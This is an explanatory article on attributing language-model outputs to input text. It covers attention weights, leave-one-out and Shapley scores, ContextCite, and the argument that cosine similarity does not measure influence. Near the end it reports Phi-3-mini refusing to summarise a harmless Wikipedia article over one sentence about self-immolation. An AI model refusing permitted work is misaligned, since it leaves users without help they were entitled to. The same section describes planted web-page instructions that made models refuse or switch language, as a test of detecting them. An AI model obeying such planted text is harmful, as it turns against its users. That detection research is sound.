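# Attention-based attribution in transformers, and why cosine similarity does not measure influence

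## Background: how a transformer mixes tokens and what an attribution score is

In the study of language models, attribution means tracing a model's output back to the parts of its input that influenced it. An attribution method gives each part a number, and a high number is supposed to mean that the part mattered. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Attention, the central operation of a transformer, uses weights to move information between words. Many attribution methods start from these weights because they resemble importance scores. Others don't use the model's internals and instead compare texts, usually with a measure called cosine similarity.

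Some people want attributions so they can check a model's output. *Attention-based attribution* (O'Neill, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes doctors who compare machine-written clinical notes with the transcript of the visit, and readers of any long document want citations they can follow up. Developers use attributions for debugging, since a good one reveals the passage that a model misread, or indicates that a statement came from the model's training rather than from any passage (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024, *ContextCite*).

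*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) includes a small example of the attribution problem. A model, Phi-3.5-mini, is given an eight-sentence report of an American football game and asked how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. Rackers, a kicker, scores from 27 yards in the fourth sentence and from 21 and 25 yards in the fifth. The model correctly answers 21 yards. The problem is to determine which sentence led to that answer.

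### From text to vectors

A transformer works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Rackers" might become two or three tokens and "21" one. The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a large table of learned numbers with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The token's row is its embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a current model meant to run on a user's own device, gives a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens and vectors of 6,656 numbers each, so the table holds about 1.34 billion numbers.

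The lookup does not encode word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding, with the pattern depending on the token's position. Many newer models instead encode position inside attention, by rotating some of the vectors there through an angle that grows with position.

Each position has one vector, which every layer of the network updates. A position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. Suppose the model has written "Neil Rackers' shortest field goal in the game was" and is about to predict the next token. It makes the prediction from the hidden state at the last position, which holds "was". The embedding of "was" is the same in every text, so the information that makes "21" a likely next token must come from other positions, through attention.

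### One attention head

Each layer contains several attention heads, units that run side by side and do the same kind of calculation with different learned numbers. A head multiplies the vector $x$ at each position by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The results are the query, the key and the value. The query belongs to the position that receives information (here "was"), the keys and values to the positions that supply it. For each supplying position $j$ the head takes the dot product of query and key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides the result by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the number of entries in a key. A function called the softmax then turns these scores into attention weights:

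$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

Some invented numbers may help. Let the scaled scores for the tokens "27", "21" and "25" be 1, 2 and 0, and pretend that there are no other tokens. The exponentials are 2.718, 7.389 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. An attention weight is a share: it lies between 0 and 1, and the weights that one position gives out in one head sum to 1. (So a token's weight can fall merely because some other token's score went up.)

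The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$ to help training. If the entries of queries and keys were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_h$, so vectors with more entries would tend to produce scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where it hardly responds to small changes, which makes the gradients used in training very small. *Muse Glimmer 30B* has keys with 128 entries, so its divisor is about 11.3.

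The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because of the causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so later tokens get a weight of exactly 0, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. During training, the model processes a whole text at once while learning to predict each next token, and without the mask each position could draw on the token it has to predict.

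In the football case, the report comes first, then the question, then the answer. The mask prevents the report's tokens from attending to the question, so their hidden states are the same whatever the question is. Only the hidden states at the question and answer tokens can depend on both the report and the question.

### The head's output as a weighted sum

The head then uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. This sum is shorter than a hidden state (it has 128 numbers in the example model), so another learned matrix, the output projection, maps it back to full size. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this step for all heads at once, joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix.

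For attribution there is a more convenient way to write the same thing, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, set out. Cut the big matrix into blocks, one per head, and let $W_O$ be the block for the head in question. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so it makes no difference whether the head sums first and projects afterwards or projects each value vector first and then sums. Projecting first gives, in the notation of Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*:

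$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, \tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $i$ is the receiving position, and $j$ runs over the positions up to and including $i$. The attention weight that $i$ gives to $j$ is $a_{ij}$, and $x_j$ is the input vector to the attention step at position $j$. The projected value vector $\tilde v_j$ is token $j$'s contribution to this head before $a_{ij}$ scales it. The head's output at position $i$ is $o_i$.

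To continue the toy case, give the projected value vectors only two entries each: (2, 0) for "27", (1, 2) for "21" and (0, 1) for "25". Then

$$o_i = 0.245\,(2, 0) + 0.665\,(1, 2) + 0.090\,(0, 1) = (1.155,\ 1.420)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attention head performs two separate calculations. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens the head moves information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves.

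The outputs of the heads in a layer simply add up. *Muse Glimmer 30B* has 32 heads in each of 52 layers, so 1,664 heads in all, every one of them with its own set of weights at every position. (To save memory, groups of 16 heads share their keys and values. Each head still has its own queries and its own block of the output projection, so the equation applies to each separately.)

### The rest of the layer, and the prediction

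The sum of the head outputs does not replace the vector at position $i$. The layer adds it on. After that comes a feed-forward layer, whose result the model adds on as well. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h} o_i^{(h)}, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

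where $h$ counts the heads. The bare $x_i$ in the first equation is the residual connection, the path that carries a token's vector unchanged past a layer so that the layer only adds to it. It follows that a hidden state at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. The embedding of "was" is still in there at the end, as one term of a long sum.

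The basic feed-forward layer, FFN in the equation, consists of two learned matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. It processes each position separately, so in the standard design information moves between tokens only through attention. This is partly why people who want to trace information look at attention.

Both equations leave out normalisation, which rescales a vector to keep its entries in a workable range. The usual version subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned adjustments. A common newer version divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The original transformer normalised after each step, whereas current models normalise the copy of the vector that goes into each step and do not normalise the residual path. So in a current model, the $x_j$ in the formula for the projected value vector is the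 normalised hidden state.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at "was" by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "21" gets a high probability, the model will probably pick it, append it to the text, and run again to get "yards". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum.

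Models from late 2026 follow the textbook transformer described above only in part. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the published designs of 14 model families and classes 17 of the 27 designs from 2026 as hybrids, which combine different mechanisms for using earlier text. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the mask in three of every four layers also excludes tokens outside a 2,048-token window, so a token further back gets no weight in 39 of the 52 layers. In Kimi K3 and the main Qwen3.8 models, three of every four layers compress the preceding text into a running summary of fixed size and have no softmax weights over individual tokens. All eleven of the high-performing models with downloadable weights that the survey compares can still retrieve individual tokens in some way, so something like the weighted sum above remains in each.

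### Sources, scores and cosine similarity

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the term "source" for a piece of input that receives a score. A source can be any subset of the input's tokens, such as a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word. Their own work mostly uses sentences, which gives eight sources for the football report. An attribution method is a function that takes the sources $s_1, \dots, s_d$, with the model, the question and the response held fixed, and returns $d$ attribution scores, one per source. Each score is meant to express how much its source influenced the response.

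*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) applies this definition to retrieved documents, worked examples in a prompt and earlier turns of a conversation. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues extend it to the reasoning that some models write before they answer, treating parts of the reasoning as sources for the final response. The definition can also be used to attribute only part of an output, such as the words "21 yards", by treating the words before it as given.

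What the definition does not fix is how to get the numbers, and one cheap way is cosine similarity. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ it is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The vectors $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$ have dot product $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$. Each has length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so their cosine similarity is $24/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors that point the same way. Doubling $u$ to $(6, 8)$ doubles both the dot product and the length of $u$, so the cosine similarity is still 0.96, because it compares directions and ignores length. The scores inside an attention head are dot products divided by a fixed number, so they do depend on length.

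### Which sentence led to the answer?

The reader of the football report could mean the sentence most similar to the answer. O'Neill and colleagues describe the usual procedure for finding it. A program feeds the answer and each sentence to an embedding model, a separate network that produces one vector for a whole stretch of text. It then picks the sentence whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the answer's vector. (In this field, "embedding" can mean the vector of a token or the vector of a text.) The fourth and fifth sentences both mention a field goal by Rackers; the fourth has the kicker's full name, and the fifth has the number 21.

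The reader could also mean the sentence that receives the most attention. Attention weights belong to pairs of tokens, so scoring a sentence requires combining them. For each head, Cohen-Wang and colleagues sum the weights on the sentence's tokens and average over the answer's tokens. This gives one score per head, but heads differ. In this example, one head in layer 19 puts high weight on "27", "21" and "25", while two other heads put high weight on parts of the report that seem unrelated to the question. A simple method averages the scores over all heads in all layers. O'Neill and colleagues, in their own example, average over only the heads in the 40th layer of Qwen2.5-32B.

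The remaining candidate is the sentence whose removal changes the answer. To find it, we delete a sentence, run the model again on the rest of the report, and record how far the probability of "21 yards" falls. Without the fifth sentence, the only field goal left in the report is the one from 27 yards.

These procedures also require different kinds of access. Comparing texts requires only the texts, which are all that many closed models return to customers. Getting the attention weights requires running a model whose internals are open to inspection. Deletion requires only the probabilities the model reports, but it needs a separate run for every sentence, which means eight runs here and could mean thousands for a long document.

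## Influence as the effect of removing text

Deleting a sentence from the football report and running the model again tests whether the sentence affects the answer, which comparing two texts does not. The influence of a source on an output is how much removing or replacing the source changes the output's probability. Influence depends on the model, the output and the rest of the prompt, so the same sentence can have a large influence in one prompt and none in another.

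Often people instead want to know whether a source supports the output, meaning that it states or implies the same thing, whether or not the model used it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) called the search for support corroborative attribution and the search for influence contributive attribution. They wanted to clear up confusion over the word "attribution", which some researchers used for teaching models to add citations and others for tracing outputs back to training examples, although a citation does little to explain why a model produced an output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later extended the distinction from training data to the text in a prompt.

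### Where influence and support come apart

Suppose Phi-3.5-mini had answered "25 yards" in the football case. A likely explanation is that the model used the fifth sentence, which has both 21 and 25, and picked the wrong number. If so, deleting the sentence would make "25 yards" much less probable, so the sentence has a large influence on the answer. But the sentence contradicts the answer, since 21 is less than 25. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that in such a case a search by influence finds the misread sentence, while a search for supporting sentences may find nothing.

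A source can also support an output without influencing it. If a model learned a fact in training, it may produce the fact even without the passage that states it, and the passage then gets a score near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a model reads that a man was born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The passage influences the second sentence through the first. But attribution of the second sentence treats the first as given, so deleting the passage hardly changes the probability of "34".

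Measured influence can be used to test a model's claims about what information it used. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) has models end their answers with a list of the outside information they relied on. Leaving out information that influenced the answer counts as an omission, and listing information that had no influence counts as a false attribution. A model that always claims influence scores 0.50, and so does a model that never claims it.

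### Leave-one-out scores

Write $P(X)$ for the probability that the model assigns to the response when the prompt contains the question and only the sources in the set $X$, and let $C$ be the set of all sources. The leave-one-out score of source $s_i$ is the drop in log-probability when that source alone goes missing:

$$\text{LOO}_i = \log P(C) - \log P(C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

The response stays fixed. After each deletion, a program feeds the model the original response and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the probability of "21 yards" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without the fifth sentence, that sentence scores $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$. A negative score means that the source made the response less likely, which could happen with the fourth sentence because it contains a distracting 27.

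Because of the logarithm, the score measures ratios. A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both score $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, even though most people would care much more about the first.

### When two sentences state the same fact

Leave-one-out can miss influence entirely when two sentences give the same information. Suppose sentences A and B each state the answer, and the model gives that answer with probability 0.9 if it has either sentence or both, and with probability 0.1 if it has neither. Removing A leaves B in place, so the probability stays at 0.9 and A scores $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.9 = 0$. B scores 0 for the same reason, even though removing both sentences would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.1.

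Zeros like these can cause errors in methods that use leave-one-out scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* uses the scores to decide whether a response drew on the prompt or on the model's training. The procedure sets negative scores to zero, converts the rest to shares of their total, and credits the prompt only for sources with at least an equal share. If no score is positive, it attributes the whole response to training, which would be wrong for A and B.

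The Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, avoids the zeros by also looking at smaller sets of sources. With $d$ sources, and with $P$ as the quantity to divide, the formula that Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, use becomes

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{X \subseteq C \setminus \{s_i\}} \frac{P(X \cup \{s_i\}) - P(X)}{\binom{d-1}{|X|}}$$

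This is the average amount that source $i$ adds, taken over every possible order of adding the sources to the prompt. With two sources, there are two orders. If A goes in first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 0.8. If B goes in first, A adds nothing. A's average is therefore 0.4, and the same calculation gives 0.4 for B. The two values add up to 0.8, the total effect of including both sentences.

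A straight-line fit gives the same numbers. Let $a$ be 1 if A is in the prompt and 0 if not, and likewise $b$ for B. The least-squares fit to all four cases is $0.3 + 0.4a + 0.4b$. (With more than two sources, the plain linear fit and the Shapley value generally differ.)

These scores also have a limit. *TracLLM* (2025) considers two texts that support an output only when both are present. If the output's probability is 0.9 with both texts and 0.1 otherwise, leave-one-out credits each text with the full drop of 0.8 in plain probability, so the drops sum to twice the actual effect. The Shapley value and the linear fit again give each text 0.4.

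| Sentences in the prompt | Either is enough: actual | Either is enough: linear fit | Both needed: actual | Both needed: linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

So two sentences can each score 0.4 whether they are interchangeable or are two halves of one argument. This seems a fair way to share credit, but it wrongly predicts the effect of deleting A in both cases, where the true drops are 0 and 0.8 respectively. The fit also includes a probability of 1.1 and one below zero.

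Duplicates are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports, papers and slide decks. For about one in five questions in their main test sample, an exact copy of a needed fact appeared outside the location the benchmark marks as the evidence. For financial reports, in a larger pooled sample, the figure was 54%.

They then selected facts with copies, kept a copy in the input, and covered the text with gray boxes or, for a text-only model, a placeholder. Across four models, 76–94% of the correct answers survived when only the marked location was hidden, and 20–53% survived when every known copy was. Between 41% and 56% survived the smaller deletion and failed under the larger one, so a test that removes one location would have missed the dependence. (The numbers rest on 25 to 32 correct answers per model.)

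Hiding one location tests whether the model needs that location, and hiding all of them tests whether it needs the fact, but Yuan and colleagues stress that neither test reveals which copy the model read. The toy case has the same limitation, because a model that always takes the answer from A, and uses B only when A is missing, would produce the same four probabilities.

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most prompts, because the number of subsets doubles with every source. The eight-sentence football report has 256 subsets, and 98 sentences have about $3 \times 10^{29}$. The usual remedy is to sample random orders and add the sources one at a time, which *TracLLM* describes as inaccurate with few orders and very computationally intensive with many. Xiao and colleagues compute exact values in polynomial time by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour classifier,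 which predicts each response token from the context tokens whose preceding text has the most similar vectors. The values then describe the classifier's votes, so they measure the language model's dependence on its prompt only to the extent that the classifier behaves like the model.

*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) finds that Shapley values are more accurate than leave-one-out for cutting useless passages from a prompt, but that leave-one-out is a reasonable choice when compute is limited.

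### ContextCite: a linear fit to random deletions

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the linear fit to prompts with dozens or hundreds of sources by running the model on a small random sample of the possible deletions.

The procedure tosses a fair coin for each source, which gives a list $v$ of ones (keep) and zeros (delete). It deletes the sources marked zero, runs the model on the remaining text, and records the probability $f(v)$ of the original response. It does this $n$ times, with new coin tosses each time.

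Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but a linear fit can go outside that range, which is why the toy fit gave 1.1. ContextCite therefore fits the logit, $g(v) = \ln\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$, which can take any value. A probability of 0.1 becomes −2.20, 0.9 becomes 2.20 and 0.99 becomes 4.60.

The fit itself uses LASSO, a form of linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j) - b - w \cdot v_j\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

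The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, so only a few sources have nonzero weights. ContextCite uses the weights $w_i$ directly as attribution scores. For the duplicate sentences, a logit fit over all four cases without the penalty gives each sentence a weight of 2.20, half of the full difference of 4.39, so the two sentences split the credit as before.

Sparsity is what makes the method affordable. One of the examples in the paper is a response by Llama-3-8B about the weather in Antarctica, with 98 sentences as sources and only 32 random deletions. Ordinary regression cannot settle 98 weights from 32 results, since infinitely many solutions fit them perfectly. If only $k$ sources matter, though, the number of deletions required grows roughly as $k \log d$, and a generated statement usually depends on few sources. In the Antarctic example two sentences did nearly all the work, and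 removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each. The 32 runs can go in parallel and serve for every statement in the response, but they still cost about 32 times as much as generating it. (AT2, a later method from the same group, learns to predict the effects of deletion from attention.)

Yuan and colleagues found the same split of credit when they ran ContextCite on their documents. With a copy present, the marked passage received about a third of the score of a passage without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All copies together scored about as much as a single passage would have. A user who looks only at the top few sources could easily miss the fact.

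### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts that reduce the cost of a separate run for every source.

Because of the causal mask, deleting the fifth sentence leaves the keys and values for the first four unchanged in every layer, so a program can cache them from the full run and recompute only what comes after the gap. This saves about half the work in theory, averaged over all positions, and made the runs about 1.6 times as fast in practice. The scores changed by no more than rounding error.

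With grouping, the program first scores whole paragraphs by deleting them. It then builds a shorter prompt from the highest-scoring paragraphs and deletes individual sentences only from that prompt. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the correlation between the two was 0.97. They would differ if two sentences in a paragraph stated the same fact, because each sentence would score zero but the paragraph would not. Such repetition was therefore presumably rare in that data.

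The largest reduction in computation comes from using a proxy, a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the response, and the proxy then scores that response with each source deleted. Liu and colleagues compared proxies with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA. The leave-one-out scores of an 8-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the large model, and the correlation for a 1-billion-parameter proxy was 0.88. Alternatively, the proxy can discard only the unimportant sources, and the large model can score the rest. Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast.

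Those correlations date from 2024 and concern one family of models on one kind of question. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about a passage and found much less agreement between leave-one-out scores. They report squared correlations, so the comparable HotpotQA figures are 0.88 and 0.77. The median over all pairs of models was 0.451, and the highest value was 0.826, for two versions of Llama 70B. Two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the kind of pair a proxy method relies on, reached only 0.561. The models' predictions agreed better than their attributions did (a median of 0.718), so a proxy that gives the same answers may still depend on different sentences. The set-ups differ, but a proxy still needs to be checked on the task at hand.

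The newest work on reducing computation, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), replaces such rules of thumb with a guarantee. It turns each deletion into a continuous variable that gradually masks attention to a token, and treats the response's log-probability as a smooth function of all these variables. One pass of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the slope at the full prompt. The method then uses random directions to estimate the curvature and higher-order terms, and runs an exact deletion for the few tokens with the largest expected errors. To reach an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations however long the prompt is, though each takes more compute than an ordinary run.

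The guarantee holds if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The guarantee doesn't help with duplicated passages, because the exact leave-one-out scores that the method approximates are zero for them.

### Four measures of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well attribution scores match what drives the model's output. Researchers mostly measure it by deleting more text. In the table, $\tau_i$ is the attribution score of source $i$, $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring sources, $S$ is any set that a method selects as its explanation, $V_1, \dots, V_m$ are random sets of sources, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation.

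| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k drop | $\log P(C) - \log P(C \setminus T_k)$ | A large value rewards a method for putting at the top those sources whose joint removal hurts the response most. |
| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | $\rho\big(\{P(V_j)\},\ \{\sum_{i \in V_j} \tau_i\}\big)$ | A large value rewards scores whose sums put random deletions in the right order of effect. |
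| Comprehensiveness | $P(C) - P(C \setminus S)$ | A large value rewards a selection that leaves nothing behind from which the model could still produce the response. |
| Sufficiency | $P(C) - P(S)$ | A small value rewards a selection that is enough for the response without the rest of the prompt. |

Sign conventions vary between papers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) defines sufficiency as how much of the response's likelihood the selected sentences retain, and treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as good.

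The four measures give different results on the duplicate sentences. The top-1 drop is 0 whichever sentence a method ranks first, while the top-2 drop is 2.20. Sentence A alone has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is as bad as an irrelevant sentence's. If the LDS uses the four possible subsets as its random sets, equal scores for A and B give a rank correlation of 0.82, and putting all the credit on one sentence gives 0.58. Leave-one-out scores both sentences 0, which implies the same effect for every subset, so its correlation is undefined. No pair of scores can exceed 0.82 here, because the LDS adds scores and the true effects don't add.

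Cohen-Wang and colleagues used top-k drop and LDS to test ContextCite on news summaries and two sets of questions, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and the other baselines. For $k = 1$, no method can beat leave-one-out, which ranks sources by exactly that drop, so any advantage has to come from removing several sources together. The LDS favours ContextCite because it uses the same sort of random deletions that the method fits. The models are small and now old, so the result is best read as historical evidence for linear fits.

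### Can a transformer be additive at all?

A linear fit treats the prompt as a sum in which each source contributes a fixed amount. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) proved that transformers cannot represent such sums over their input tokens, except in trivial cases. This seems to contradict ContextCite.

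The proof uses inputs that repeat a single word. If a classifier's output were a sum of word weights and "perfect" had weight 1.5, one "perfect" would give 1.5 and two would give 3.0. In a transformer, the first layer's value vectors for identical tokens are identical. The attention weights sum to 1, so each head averages copies of one vector and returns that same vector, however many copies there are. The next layer again receives identical vectors, and the same argument applies at every layer up to the output, which therefore cannot grow with the number of words.

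The theorem leaves out position information, which could in principle let a model count. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not use it this way in practice. They also trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial data with exactly additive labels. When the input repeated the word "perfect", the transformers produced almost constant outputs, while simple fully connected networks followed the sum fairly well.

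The two results are compatible. The theorem rules out an exact sum over tokens that holds for every possible sequence up to some length. ContextCite needs only an approximate sum over sentences, for one response, on the texts that remain after deletions from one prompt. A function that is not additive overall can still be close to additive on that small set of texts. But the mechanism in the proof could still make linear fits inaccurate. It is the extreme case of the duplicate-sentence problem, in which a second copy adds nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that linearity would fail when many sources contain the same information. Their fits were also weaker with single words as sources, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

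ContextCite shows that additivity was a good approximation for typical prompts in its tests. The approximation may still be poor for a particular prompt, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few deletions out of the fit and checking whether the fitted linear model predicts their effects.

Leemann and colleagues offer a replacement for the sum, a model they named SLALOM, with two numbers per token instead of one. The value $v$ is the token's effect on its own, and the importance $s$ determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

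$$F(t_1, \dots, t_m) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_{n=1}^{m} e^{s(t_n)}}\; v(t_i)$$

SLALOM computes a weighted average, as an attention head does, so repeating a token does not change the output. In a test on classifiers of review sentiment, with up to ten random tokens removed, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the closest competitor. It ranked tokens by importance about as well as an approximation to Shapley values that gives each token one number. SLALOM's second number per token seems useful mainly for predicting how far the output will move, and much less for choosing which words to look at first.

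## Why text similarity does not show what a model used

Deleting sources requires extra runs of the model, so many products compare texts instead. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of services that write clinical notes for doctors. Some of these services claim to show which parts of a conversation influenced each line of the note. If such a service rents a closed model that returns only text, it typically computes its scores using cosine similarity.

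### Chunk, embed and rank

A program cuts the input and the output into chunks and ranks the input chunks by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to that of one output chunk. In a demonstration of the procedure, O'Neill and colleagues cut at every new line and full stop and displayed the three highest-ranked chunks. With $r$ for the output chunk, $s_i$ for the $i$-th input chunk and $E$ for the embedding model, the score is

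$$\text{sim}_i = \cos\big(E(s_i),\, E(r)\big)$$

The embedding model is usually far smaller than the model that generated the output. Xiao and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small as a baseline, and Liu and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model.

In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025), Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues treat cosine similarity as a measure of influence. They put 280 questions about political parties in Japan and the United States to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, and collected 4,200 answers. For each cited page, they compared every sentence of the page with every sentence of the answer and kept the highest cosine similarity. They took 0.9 or more as a sign that the answer directly reflected the page, and less than 0.8 as a sign that it reflected the page only minimally.

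The paper describes this step as quantifying the influence of the cited content on the answer, but the step doesn't test what the answer would have been without the page. Keeping the highest similarity score over all sentence pairs also favours long pages, because they have more sentences that could match by chance.

### The argument from model-independence

Cosine similarity cannot measure influence because it leaves out the model that wrote the output and the rest of the prompt. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

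1. The score depends on the two texts and the embedding model, and on nothing else.
2. The same output can come about in different ways. Two models can write the same sentence, and one model can write it both with the source in its prompt and without it.
3. The influence of the source differs between these cases. If the model never had the source in its prompt, the influence is zero.
4. The cosine score is the same in all of these cases, so it cannot vary with influence.

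Leave-one-out scores are computed from the probabilities of the model that wrote the output, so a different model or prompt can change them. Switching to another embedding model changes the cosine scores and may change which chunk ranks highest, even though the output was produced in the same way.

This independence is not a problem when the goal is to find sources that support an output. Worledge and colleagues point out that if another model produced the same output, the same sources would still support it. They classify a 2022 question-answering system that ranks paragraphs by cosine similarity as one that looks for support.

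A reasonable objection is that the model produces the output, so the output's wording is evidence about what the model used. Teachers detect copied essays from their wording, without seeing the student write them. If a prompt contains a random 32-character code and the model's answer repeats it, the model almost certainly took the code from the prompt.

That is correct, so similarity can be a clue to influence. The strength of the clue depends on how probable the output would have been without the source. A model could practically never produce a random code without the source, but it could easily write a well-known fact from memory. The leave-one-out score includes that probability, and cosine similarity does not. The argument therefore leaves open how well similarity and influence agree in practice, which depends on the actual outputs and sources.

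### Six cases

**A fact the model already knew.** Suppose a passage states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and the model's answer repeats the sentence word for word. The cosine similarity is exactly 1. If the probability of the answer is 0.99 with the passage and 0.98 without it, the leave-one-out score is $\ln(0.99/0.98) \approx 0.01$. Now replace Germany and Berlin with a country and a capital that somebody has just made up. The cosine similarity is again 1, but the probability without the passage might be 0.001, which gives a leave-one-out score of 6.90. (The probabilities are invented.)

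A prompt might contain last year's and this year's versions of a contract clause, where the notice period has changed from 30 days to 60. The model answers "60 days". Deleting the new clause, but not the old one, would probably change the answer. But the clauses share almost all their words, so their cosine scores are likely to be almost equal.

In a similar test by Xiao and colleagues, the prompt is a long list of randomly generated keys and values, and the model has to return the value for one key. Cosine similarity picked the right pair in 57.81% of 500 examples, although a plain search for the exact string would have found it every time. If two passages are exact copies, neither cosine similarity, which scores them equally, nor leave-one-out can show which one the model used.

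In the football example, suppose again that the model misread the fifth sentence and answered "25 yards". Cosine similarity would probably rank that sentence, which did influence the answer, high. But the sentence contains both 21 and 25, so it would probably score about the same for the correct answer, "21 yards". A reader who took the high score as confirmation of the answer would miss the error.

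**An instruction that shares no words with the answer.** Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could find planted instructions, such as an attacker might hide in a web page that a model reads. Some of these instructions made the model refuse a harmless request or reply in another language. A refusal like "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" has little in common with the text of the page or with the instruction behind it, so similarity offers little to go on. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. (Some planted instructions would be easier for cosine similarity. One told the model to begin its answer with certain words, which would then appear in both texts.)

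In one case, an ordinary sentence also had this effect. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, in New York State, and ContextCite traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation. The model refused to discuss that subject even when the article contained no planted text.

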